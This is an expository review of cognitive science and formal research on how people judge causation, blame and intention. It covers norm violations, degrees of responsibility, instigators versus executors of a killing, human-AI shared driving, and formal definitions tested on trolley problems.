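Suppose, for illustration, that people imagine a permitted act happening 80% of the time and a forbidden one 20% of the time. If Smith is allowed to take pens, he takes one on 80 of 100 imagined mornings. On 64 of those the assistant takes one too, so the pens run out and Smith's act passes the sufficiency test. On the other 20 mornings he leaves the pen, there is no shortage, and his act passes the necessity test. The causal strength of his act is therefore (64 + 20)/100 = 0.84. If the rule forbids him to take pens, he takes one on only 20 mornings, and 16 of these end in a shortage. He leaves the pen on the other 80, and his act passes the necessity test on all of them, so its causal strength rises to (16 + 80)/100 =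 0.96.

An example of a disjunctive structure is an office alarm that goes off if at least one person is in the room. Suzy and Billy both walk in. If Billy is allowed to be there, he is present in 80 of 100 imagined scenes and the alarm goes off in all 80, so his causal strength is 0.80. In the other 20 he stays away and Suzy sets off the alarm anyway, so those scenes fail the necessity test. If Billy is breaking a rule, people mostly imagine him staying away and the alarm going off without him, so his causal strength drops to 0.20.

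| Who broke a rule | Strength of C, conjunctive | Strength of C, disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The person who did C | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| The person who did A | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.20 |

### Tests in both structures

Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work on whether breaking a rule might make someone seem less of a cause, so they tested this in two experiments. In the first, 426 people each read one of four stories about Suzy and Billy, one of which involved the motion detector. Suzy always followed the rules, while Billy either followed them or broke one. Either both people's actions were needed for the outcome, or one person's was enough. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy had caused the outcome. The second experiment had 370 participants and replaced the broken rules with improbable events.

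| Norm | Structure | Rating with violation | Rating without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Conjunctive | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Conduct | Disjunctive | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Frequency | Conjunctive | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Frequency | Disjunctive | 3.89 | 4.67 |

All four comparisons went in the predicted direction, but the sizes of the effects fit the formula less well. For a given drop in P(C), the formula never gives a larger change in the conjunctive structure than in the disjunctive one, but the ratings changed more in the conjunctive stories. Icard and colleagues claim to predict only the direction of each effect, so the formula is better evidence about which way a violation shifts people's judgments than about how much.

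The table of illustrative strengths also contains a less obvious prediction. In the conjunctive structure, breaking a rule adds 0.12 to a person's causal strength if the other person behaved properly, but 0.48 if the other person also broke a rule. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern for both moral norms (1,000 people) and norms of proper functioning (3,000 people).

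### How one person's violation affects another's rating

In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case from 1870, the defendant sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child found it and was injured. The court decided that the seller was not the cause of the injuries, because the mother and aunt had been negligent.

In *Causal superseding*, Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) gave that name to the effect in which one person's violation makes another person seem less of a cause. They explain it through sufficiency. The sale was enough to injure the child only because the relatives were careless. Carelessness is abnormal, so people readily imagine the gunpowder in a safer place, where the sale does no harm. In the table, this is the drop from 0.84 to 0.36.

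In their first experiment, 60 participants judged a story about a couple, Sue and Bill, who acquire a pair of bookends. Sue buys the left one from an antique shop, and Bill gets the right one from a friend, buying it in one version and stealing it in the other. When Bill stole his, participants rated him as more of a cause of the couple's owning the pair (5.97 compared with 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also rated Sue as less of a cause (3.37 compared with 4.40), although she did the same thing in both versions.

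Kominsky and colleagues had meant owning the bookends to be a neutral outcome, but participants thought it was worse when one bookend was stolen, so participants might have been trying to clear Sue of something bad. In a second experiment, with 120 people, two employees, Billy and Suzy, access a central computer at the same moment and unexpectedly delete some emails. The emails contain important customer information in one version and dangerous viruses in the other. When the emails contained viruses, Suzy's rating as a cause still fell from 4.27 to 2.90 if Billy had broken a rule, although participants had no reason to excuse her for a good result.

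Earlier research counts against another explanation, that people treat causation as a fixed quantity, so that giving more of it to Billy leaves less for Suzy. It found that people hold every contributor fully responsible when each was necessary. Simple sharing also doesn't explain why the effect depends on how many people are needed to cause the outcome. With a motion detector that needs two people to set it off, Suzy's rating fell from 4.11 to 2.46 when Billy wasn't supposed to be there. With one that needs only one person, her ratings were almost the same (4.62 and 4.53).

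The last experiment involved no wrongdoing. Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice, and wins if the coin comes up heads and the dice total is high enough. People were less willing to say that he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 on the dice than when he needed more than 2 (2.88 compared with 5.19). The difference disappeared when either the coin or the dice could win the game.

### Which alternatives come to mind?

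Several theories make the same predictions about stories with two causes, so we can't learn much from these stories about how people choose the scenes they imagine. Quillien and Lucas (2023) therefore designed more complicated games in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*. They also proposed a rival model that differs from Icard and colleagues' model in two ways.

The first difference is in the sampling. Quillien and Lucas think that people imagine scenes that are likely but also close to what happened. For each background event, the model copies the actual result with probability s and otherwise draws a new one from the usual odds:

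P(imagining x) = s × [1 if x happened, 0 if not] + (1 − s) × Pr(x).

Suppose Alice draws a green ball from a box in which only one ball in ten is green. If s = 0.5, she draws green in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the imagined games, although the real probability is 10%. A value of s = 0.73 best fitted people's ratings.

The second difference is that, in this model, people judge a candidate cause by its correlation with the outcome across all these scenes, instead of testing for necessity and sufficiency. An event is a strong cause if the outcome tends to occur in scenes with the event and not in scenes without it.

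With two causes, both models predict that an abnormal event will seem more of a cause in a conjunctive structure and less of one in a disjunctive structure. They disagree about whether the probability of one event, A, affects how much the other, C, seems a cause in the disjunctive case. Icard and colleagues' model predicts that it makes no difference, and the motion detector results agree with this. The correlation model implies that C should seem more of a cause when A was unlikely. Quillien and Lucas reanalysed the data from *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* and found that people's ratings followed the correlation model's prediction.

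Their own first study distinguished the models more clearly. A player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. In two of the urns, one ball in ten is coloured, and in the other two, nine in ten are. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. Because necessity is therefore 0, the model of Icard and colleagues gives higher causal scores to the likely draws, whereas the correlation model gives higher scores to the unlikely ones. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average rating of 6.45 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the likely draws 5.35.

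In the next game, there were three urns of 20 balls, with 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls, and the player needed two coloured balls to win. One group saw the player draw a coloured ball from each urn. They rated the draw from the middle urn highest (6.52), followed by the unlikely draw (5.52) and the likely one (5.12). The correlation model can explain this because in many of the imagined games, the player draws a coloured ball from the third urn but not the first, so the result depends on the middle one.

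A second group saw the same game, except that the urn with 19 coloured balls had produced a black one. This group rated that unlikely draw highest, at 7.65, compared with 6.36 for the middle urn. The odds were the same for both groups, so people must have taken account of what actually happened. The full correlation model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99, compared with 0.67 for the model of Icard and colleagues and 0.25 for a version of the correlation model that ignored the actual result. Those correlations rest on only five averages, so the reversal between the two groups is stronger evidence.

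These results favour Quillien and Lucas in games of chance, where nobody breaks a rule. In the pen case, professors usually do take pens, so a formula based on ordinary odds gives no reason to imagine Smith leaving one. The formula works there only if a forbidden act counts as less probable than it is, as Icard and colleagues assumed. So although the two models differ in how they say people use the alternatives they imagine, both need rules as well as odds to explain which alternatives come to mind.

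### Does blame come first?

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people first decide that someone deserves blame, and that this motivates them to call that person a cause, with little regard for what the person actually contributed. Other researchers add that people can also be motivated to excuse someone. If a driver speeds because the accelerator malfunctions and someone dies in the crash, people may be reluctant to call the driver a cause because the driver did nothing blameworthy. Knobe describes a more general version of this view, in which people try to reason about causes as a scientist would but other factors interfere. The pen ratings would then be a mistake, whereas on the counterfactual account they result from ordinary causal reasoning.

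There is some evidence for such a bias. In one of Icard and colleagues' conjunctive stories, Billy steals from a friend, with the good result that a car starts. His violation raised his rating less in this story than in the others, a pattern Alicke and colleagues had also found earlier. Icard and colleagues suggest that, in addition to the effect their model describes, people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a good outcome.

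But a wish to blame can't easily explain the disjunctive stories. Billy behaves worse when he breaks the rule, so if people wanted to blame him, they should have rated him as more of a cause, but they rated him as less of one. A wish to blame also can't explain why an improbable dice roll made a coin flip seem less important.

### Or do people hear a different question?

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suspect that the effect arises from an ambiguity in the word "cause", which can refer to contributing to an outcome or to being accountable for it. Someone who hears "Who caused the problem?" as "Who should answer for it?" will naturally name Smith. On this view, people are answering a question about accountability, so naming Smith is not a mistake about causation.

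Samland and Waldmann tested the idea with a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni. The garden's owner wants them both to use the same fertiliser, but Benni uses a different one, and the plants they tend together dry up. Benni's violation affected people's judgments of the gardeners but not of the chemicals. Their judgments also depended on whether Benni had ignored the instruction, never received it or been lied to about it. This is what one would expect if people were judging accountability, since chemicals can't be held accountable and ignorance can be an excuse.

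In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) repeated the experiment and analysed answers from 439 people. Before asking about causes, they asked whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener could have done differently, or how things could have been different with each chemical. The answers followed much the same pattern as the causal judgments. People can imagine Benni choosing differently without imagining anything different about the chemical, so the gardeners' story fits the counterfactual account as well.

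To separate the two explanations, Phillips and Kominsky needed an object that violates a norm of its own, so they invented a vending machine with several levers. Professor Smith pulls the red lever, an assistant pulls the black one, and later a student who needs a pencil for a test can't get one. In one version, the department doesn't allow professors to take pencils. In another, Smith is allowed to use the machine and wants an eraser, but the red lever malfunctions and also releases a broken pencil. Participants said who or what had caused the student's problem.

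The researchers analysed answers from 258 people, who distinguished clearly between these versions. When Smith broke the department's rule, they preferred to name him as the cause over the assistant but did not prefer his lever over the other one. When the red lever malfunctioned, they preferred it over the black lever but did not prefer Smith over the assistant. A lever can't be accountable for anything, so the accountability view doesn't explain the second result, and a motive to blame hardly explains it either. Rarity doesn't explain it, because the lever often malfunctioned in the story.

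Phillips and Kominsky then gave 601 people the version in which everyone and everything behaved normally. They asked some of them to think of ways things could have gone differently for Smith, and others to do the same for the lever. This shifted causal judgments in the same way as a real violation. This result and the lower ratings for rule-breakers in disjunctive stories are the best evidence that norms affect causal judgments by changing which alternatives people imagine.

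One of Samland and Waldmann's findings is still hard to explain on the counterfactual account. In *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions*, participants learned how the causes worked by observing repeated trials instead of reading a description, and norms no longer influenced their causal judgments. If a forbidden act always draws attention to its alternative, it should do so however people learned the facts. A defender of the account could reply that people who have watched many trials have already seen what happens without each cause and don't need to imagine it. The vending machine experiment doesn't rule out the simpler reading that some people who name Smith as the cause mean that he is accountable.

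## How do people divide responsibility among several agents?

Knowing that several people caused an outcome doesn't tell us how responsible each of them is. Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No voter could have changed the result alone, so none passes the but-for test, although all contributed to the win. In a 6–5 vote, any of the winner's supporters could have changed the result. A supporter in the closer vote seems more responsible, and Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to calculate how much more.

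### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

Their degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the agent pivotal. An agent who is not a cause gets 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before the score stood at 6–5 and the remaining voter could decide it. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the 6–5 vote k = 0, and each of the winner's six supporters has a degree of responsibility of 1. The five who voted for the loser have 0.

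By the same calculation, each arsonist's degree of responsibility is 1 in the conjunctive forest and 1/2 in the disjunctive one. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because each measures how close one agent came to deciding the outcome.

The calculation relies on the earlier versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition because it involves imagining people voting differently. Holding something at its actual value doesn't count as a change, so Suzy's degree of responsibility for the broken bottle is 1 if we may hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit it. If we have to imagine that Billy didn't throw, her degree is 1/2.

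This measure of responsibility gives some odd results. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the winner's supporters in a 100–99 election, though any of them could fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. American tort law also differs from this measure. If both children's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at once and either would have broken it, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money.

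The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. For blame, Chockler and Halpern go back to the moment before the act and list the situations the agent considered possible, each with a probability. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility:

degree of blame = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

In one example, ten excellent marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds a live bullet and the other nine hold blanks, and none of the men knows which is which. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each man thought he had a one in ten chance of firing the live bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

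A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank would have a degree of blame of 0, even if his bullet killed the prisoner. This looks too lenient if he had good reason to know better. In that case, one can instead apply the formula to the beliefs he should have had.

### Counting the ways to become pivotal

Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado found in 2010 that people's ratings of players in team games closely followed the degree of responsibility. But all the players in a game had the same role, so a cruder rule that splits blame equally among everyone who failed could predict similar ratings. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) gave players different roles so that the two accounts would predict different ratings.

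In their first experiment, 83 students read about a team of four chefs on a cooking show. Two of them each make a starter, and the other two make the main dish and the dessert. The team wins if the main dish, the dessert and at least one starter succeed. The team loses in every version, and the students rated each chef's blame on a seven-point scale.

When all four chefs failed, one of the starter chefs got an average blame rating of 5.55. This fell to 4.46 if the other starter succeeded, but barely changed (5.43) if one of the other two dishes did. Equal sharing can't explain this difference, since three people share the blame in both cases. The degree of responsibility can explain at least part of it. If the other starter succeeds, it would have to fail before this chef could become pivotal, so k rises from 2 to 3 and blame should fall. But if another dish succeeds, k falls from 2 to 1,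 and blame did not rise as this predicts. In a second experiment, with 61 students and a computer game of the same structure, blame rose only when both of the other necessary players succeeded, which made the failing player pivotal (6.95 compared with 5.75 on a scale from 0 to 10).

The ratings departed from the formula in another way. When everyone failed, people blamed the two players whose success was indispensable more than the two who could stand in for each other, although k was 2 for all four. Zultan and colleagues noticed that the indispensable players had more ways to become pivotal. The dessert chef would have been pivotal if the main dish and either of the starters had succeeded, which makes two possible paths. A starter chef has only one, in which both the main dish and the dessert succeed. They therefore replaced k with

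k = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …),

where n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of changes along each path. The dessert chef has two paths of two changes, so k = 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2. For a starter chef, it remains 1/3.

They tested the new formula on another team in an experiment with 40 participants. This team wins if player D succeeds together with either C or both A and B, but all four players fail.

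| Player | What would make the player pivotal | Degree, shortest path only | Degree, all paths | Average blame (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | C succeeds, or A and B both do | 0.50 | 0.60 | 19.25 |
| C | D succeeds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 15.35 |
| A | B and D succeed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13.00 |
| B | A and D succeed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 13.35 |

People blamed D more than C, as only the new formula predicts. Neither formula predicts that C's blame would fall to 11.87 when B succeeded, because C was still one change away from being pivotal. Zultan and colleagues leave open whether people count paths in their heads. The number of paths may instead reflect how easily people can imagine a situation in which the player matters.

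### What an act reveals about the person

A penalty taker shoots to the right 80% of the time. The goalkeeper knows this but dives left and saves the shot. On a game show, a contestant bets that a spinner will stop on blue, which covers only 20% of it, and wins. Both people were pivotal, because each would have failed by choosing differently. If responsibility depended only on pivotality, their low odds of success should not affect how much credit they get.

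Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues found in *Lucky or clever?* (2018) that goalkeepers got more credit for saving a shot in the unlikely direction than in the likely one, while contestants betting on a spinner got less credit for winning on the unlikely colour. Both got more blame when they made the unlikely choice and failed. The researchers think that people give credit when an act suggests that someone will do well in future, and blame when it suggests the opposite. Saving a shot in the unlikely direction suggests that the goalkeeper can predict what the striker will do. Nobody can predict a spinner, so betting on the smaller colour suggests poor judgment, even when it wins.

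Their model makes this precise with three types of agent. An average agent follows the odds, a skilled one senses what is about to happen, and an unskilled one relies on hunches that are usually wrong. In the model, a skilled goalkeeper saves 81% of shots, an average one 58% and an unskilled one 19%. After each act, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type and recalculates how well the agent should do from now on. Then

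Responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected success) + w₂ × pivotality,

where pivotality is Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1), and the researchers fit α and the weights to people's ratings.

In a second experiment, participants learned about the three types of contestant, including those who could foresee the spinner. On average, the credit they gave contestants now hardly depended on the odds, but they fell into two groups. Those who took a lucky bet as a sign of skill gave more credit for it, while those who doubted that anyone could have such a skill gave less. This is good evidence for the model, because the two groups' ratings differed in line with their beliefs about the contestant.

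A third experiment also varied pivotality. In it, a gardener chose between two fertilisers, one with a 30% chance of making a flower grow and one with a 70% chance. Participants also learned what would have happened with the other fertiliser. They gave the gardener more credit or blame when the other fertiliser would have changed the result. Across the second and third experiments, the full model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.86, compared with 0.70 for the change in expectations alone and 0.63 for pivotality alone.

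Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues extended the model to groups in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021). Their participants read about committees voting on a policy. Forty participants rated how surprising and how important a member's vote was, and 208 others rated how responsible members were for the result. In the 24 cases both groups saw, the first group's ratings predicted the second group's well (r = 0.86), and importance carried about three times the weight of surprise.

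The importance ratings also bear on the 1–0 and 100–99 elections. People rated a vote about 22 points more important, out of 100, when it was the only yes vote on a committee that needed one than when it was one of five yes votes on a committee that needed all five, although both votes were pivotal. The two voters belonged to different parties, which might have affected the ratings, but across all 27 cases, pivotality and the number of people who had voted the same way together predicted importance better than pivotality alone. So people seem to think each person is less responsible when more people contribute to an outcome, even when every contribution was necessary.

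These votes had no moral content. In a last experiment, with 236 people, some committees voted to change the font of government documents to Arial and others voted to bring back corporal punishment in schools. Raising pivotality from 1/2 to 1 increased responsibility by about 19 points out of 100 for the font vote and by about 4 for the corporal punishment vote, which was too little to distinguish from no effect. When the researchers asked how wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment, pivotality made no difference.

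Langenhoff and colleagues suggest that in moral cases people care less about what someone's act changed and more about what it shows about their character. They did not measure what people inferred about character in this experiment, so this explanation is a conjecture. But the drop still matters for anyone who wants to compute moral responsibility from pivotality, since most of the support for the formula comes from games and other morally neutral tasks.

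### Who is more responsible for a hired killing?

In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used a set of similar stories to compare the responsibility of an instigator with that of an executor. In one story, Adam contacts Ben online, meets him and gives him instructions for attacking Veronica and making it look like an accident. Ben attacks her and she dies of her injuries. At the trial, Ben says he would never have done it if Adam had not told him to, and Adam says that Ben was the main cause.

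Suppose Adam hires Ben to kill someone. If nobody else would have stepped in, both men are equally necessary under the but-for test. If Adam could have hired someone else, he looks more necessary than Ben. British and American criminal law generally treats the person who orders a killing as at least as culpable as the person who carries it out, but participants disagreed in all four studies.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Ratings of the executor compared with the instigator |
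|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | Nothing | Higher for cause (58.4 and 41.6), blame (54.2 and 45.8) and punishment (54.4 and 45.6) |
| 2 | 256 | Whether the attack led to the outcome directly or through a later event, such as a fall | Higher either way |
| 3 | 136 | Whether each man meant the victim to die | Higher overall, but not reliably different when the instigator meant her to die |
| 4 | 384 | Both of these | Higher overall, with a smaller gap when the instigator meant the victim to die |

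In Study 4, the researchers also asked how likely the outcome would have been without each man. On average, participants put the chance at 22.6% without the executor and 14.8% without the instigator. They therefore saw the instigator as more necessary, but they still considered the executor more of a cause and blamed him more.

People blamed the instigator less when they thought the death was more likely to have happened without him, as a counterfactual account predicts. Their answers about the executor didn't predict how they judged the executor. They also thought it fairly likely (68.6%) that the instigator would have hired someone else if the executor had refused. People who thought this more likely blamed the instigator more, but they didn't reliably blame the executor less. In Wu and Gerstenberg's shipbuilding task, by contrast, people held a carpenter less responsible when a substitute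 was available.

Cheung and colleagues conclude that something other than counterfactual reasoning must explain the higher ratings for the executor, and they consider three possibilities. The first is physical force. Earlier studies found that people judge a harm more harshly when someone inflicts it with their own physical force, and only the executor touched the victim. The executor attacked someone in every story, so the studies can't show how much physical force affected the ratings. Cheung and colleagues suggest testing this with a story in which the executor poisons a drink instead.

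Another possibility is that people are sensitive to how an outcome came about. If Ben had struck differently, Veronica would have had different injuries, whereas a small change in Adam's instructions might not have changed her injuries.

The third explanation, foreseeability, can't fully account for why people hold the executor more responsible than the instigator. The instigator can be less sure of what will happen, because the executor may change his mind, lose his nerve or be interrupted, and participants did rate the outcome as more foreseeable to the executor overall. But when a later event intervened in Study 2, that difference was no longer reliable, and participants still judged the executor more of a cause, more to blame and more deserving of punishment.

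A defender of the counterfactual account can accept the second explanation, because it is also counterfactual. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues' model of colliding balls already includes a test of whether a slight change to a cause would have changed how the outcome came about. The question in Study 4 was only whether the outcome would have happened at all.

The defender can also appeal to sufficiency. Ben's attack would have killed Veronica in most circumstances, while Adam's instructions would have done so only if Ben chose to carry them out. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) varied how many background circumstances would let an action produce its effect. People held the agent more responsible when the action would have worked in more circumstances. An executor may therefore score higher on this measure than the person who instructs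 him, even if the executor is easier to replace.

Another reply is that when the executor meant to kill, average ratings of him were at or near the top of the scale in almost all conditions, so there was little variation for any counterfactual answer to predict. The gap between 22.6% and 14.8% is also modest, and most people evidently thought that both men were needed.

These replies are plausible, but they work only for a broad version of the theory. The hired killings are strong evidence against the narrower claim that people assign responsibility according to how much the outcome depended on each person. They are compatible with the claim that some combination of necessity, sufficiency and sensitivity to detail explains the ratings, but nobody has yet measured sufficiency or sensitivity to detail in these stories. Intentions and character probably matter as well. In two of the three stories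 in Study 2, the executor was a friend or acquaintance of the instigator with no clear incentive, and Cheung and colleagues suspect that people saw his willingness to help as a worse moral failing than a hired man's.

### Sharing the wheel with a machine

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (2024), Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 journeys on a simple grid. In each one, Jane is driving to work in a car with an AI assistant that can take over. Only the assistant knows which streets are congested, only Jane knows which are closed, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the assistant asks who should drive the rest of the way, and Jane decides. She is late for work in all 16 journeys.

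The journeys came in pairs with the same route and the same decisions, but in one journey of each pair, Jane would have arrived on time if she had decided differently. People rated her about 6 points out of 100 more responsible in that case, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They also held her more responsible when her decision was bad given what she knew at the time.

The researchers' model for Jane combines the chance that the other decision would have succeeded with how much one would have expected her to make that decision, given her beliefs. It predicted her average ratings much better (r = 0.83) than the number of steps she had driven did (r = 0.38). The assistant's ratings were predicted almost perfectly by the number of steps it had driven (r = 0.96), and less well by a model based mainly on what would have happened without its help (r = 0.64).

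These findings don't establish that people judge machines by a different standard, because ratings of the assistant varied little from one journey to the next and Jane, unlike the assistant, always had the final say over who drove. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that many participants judged Jane by what she had actually done. The number of steps she had driven best described the ratings of 21 of the 50 participants, while the full counterfactual model best described the ratings of only 3.

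## How can blame and intention be written as formulas?

When people judged Jane's decision about who should drive, they considered what she knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what the agent knew, but not on what the agent was trying to achieve or would have had to give up to make a better choice. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed formulas that add these two factors. They divide moral responsibility into causation, blameworthiness and intention, and use the Halpern-Pearl definition for causation. They leave the three separate because it isn't clear how people combine them.

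Both formulas start from the agent's epistemic state, which describes what the agent believed and wanted just before acting. It consists of the causal models and contexts that the agent considered possible, a probability for each, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every way things could turn out. An agent can therefore be unsure about both the facts and what causes what.

### Degree of blameworthiness

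Let a be what the agent did, a′ something the agent could have done instead, and φ the bad outcome. Pr([A = a]φ) is the probability, by the agent's own lights, that φ happens if an intervention sets the action to a. The act made the outcome more probable by

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr([A = a]φ) − Pr([A = a′]φ)).

If the alternative was at least as likely to lead to φ, δ is 0.

This number alone would blame people for not being heroes. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, then by doing nothing he raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, yet we don't usually blame him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore give each action a cost, c(a), which is the utility the agent expects to lose through the effort, time, danger or distress it involves. The degree of blameworthiness for φ, relative to a′, is

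db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N.

N can be any number larger than the highest cost of any action. The fraction equals 1 if the alternative would have cost no more than the act, and shrinks as the alternative's cost rises above the act's. If there were several alternatives, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any of them gives.

Suppose a farmer burns dead branches on a windy day and thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the fire will spread and burn down a neighbour's barn. If he took the branches to the dump instead, the barn would still have a 0.1 probability of burning down, because the summer is dry. Burning the branches costs him 1 unit of utility and going to the dump costs 5. So δ = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the difference in cost is 4. With N = 10, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.6 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.36.

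| N | (N − 4)/N | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

The larger N is, the less the trouble of going to the dump reduces the blame. At N = 6 it reduces the blame by two thirds, and at N = 400 it reduces it by almost nothing.

Suppose he could also have stood by with a hose, which would have cost 2 and lowered the probability to 0.3. At N = 6, this alternative gives 0.4 × 5/6 = 0.33, which is more than the 0.20 from the dump, so his degree of blameworthiness rises to 0.33. The high cost of one precaution doesn't excuse him if a lower-cost one would have achieved much of the same reduction in probability.

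The formula assigns blame for particular outcomes. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever would not help five of them, but it would lower the sixth person's probability of dying to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a degree of blame of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no downside, 0.8 for the sixth.

The formula uses only facts about the moment before the act, so the farmer's degree of blame is the same whether or not the barn burns down. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for what actually happened in the causal part of responsibility. They cite Fiery Cushman's finding that people judge how wrong an act was mostly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when they decide on punishment.

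### Intention

An agent intended an outcome, roughly, if the agent would have acted differently had the act been unable to affect that outcome. To work out what the agent would have done, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility. They hold the outcome at the value the act would give it and check whether some other action, a′, would then have been at least as good:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with the outcome held fixed.

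For example, Louis wants to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, so he plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would have no reason to plant it if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he would still plant it if Sibella were. He therefore intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

This simple test fails if Louis wants them both dead and either death alone would be reason enough to act. He would then plant the bomb even if one of them, whichever it was, were sure to die anyway, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by letting the test hold several outcomes fixed together. Once both deaths are certain, Louis has no reason to act, so he intended both. The set of outcomes held fixed must be as small as possible, because otherwise Sibella's death would count as intended even when Louis wanted only Rufus dead.

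They also need to distinguish what an agent wanted to affect from what the agent wanted to happen. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient wants to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if it happens. So they add that the agent must have thought the intended result was possible and at least as good as any other result the act might have had.

### The trolley and the loop

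In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. An agent can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main track ahead of the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Pulling the lever kills one man and saves five people in both versions, but people typically judge it less permissible in the loop.

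Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility for each death. Pulling the lever leads to one death in either version. To test whether the agent intended a particular result of pulling it, we imagine that the agent leaves the lever alone but the result still happens, and count the deaths. If there is at most one, the agent had no need to pull the lever once that result was certain, so the agent intended the result.

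| Result held fixed, lever not pulled | Deaths, side track | Deaths, loop |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive | 0 | 0 |
| The man dies | 6 | 6 |
| The trolley hits the man | 6 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the last row. In the loop, hitting the man stops the trolley, which saves the five. The agent therefore intended the trolley to hit him, whereas on the plain side track the collision was a side effect. The definition thus distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is only foreseen. This distinction is central to the doctrine of double effect, a moral rule about when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible.

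The man's death is unintended in both versions, since the agent in the loop case needs the collision but not the death. This result depends on the model having separate variables for the collision and the death. If a single variable covers both, the agent in the loop case intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This answer is uncomfortable because many other killers could say that they needed only the blow and so didn't intend the death.

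### How well this fits people

The main test of these ideas, *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015), used a slightly earlier definition. The paper represents the agent's choice as an influence diagram, a causal model with extra nodes for decisions and utilities. An outcome counts as intended if removing it from the diagram would change the agent's best plan.

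Observers usually don't know what an agent wants, so the program infers it from the act, much as Wu and colleagues' model does for helping and hindering. If a man diverts the trolley from one stranger towards five, the program assigns a higher probability to his having wanted to kill someone. It then predicts whether people will find the act permissible by combining the probability that he intended harm with the number of lives saved minus the number lost.

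The researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the side-track story, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. In the reported results, Hank always threw the switch. Participants said whether this was permissible, whether he did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. When his brother was on one of the tracks, the researchers also analysed ratings of whether Hank valued all lives equally or only those of loved ones.

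In every version of the trolley case, people were more likely to think that the agent meant to save than to kill. They were most likely to think he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. In the five-parameter version, intention made up 80% of the permissibility score, and a brother counted as much as 30 strangers to an agent who puts loved ones first.

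This is good evidence that people infer intentions from what an agent stood to gain. It is weaker evidence that they separate means from side effects as the definition does, because all 11 versions used the plain side track. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that people think throwing the switch is less permissible there. That finding agrees with the model only in direction.

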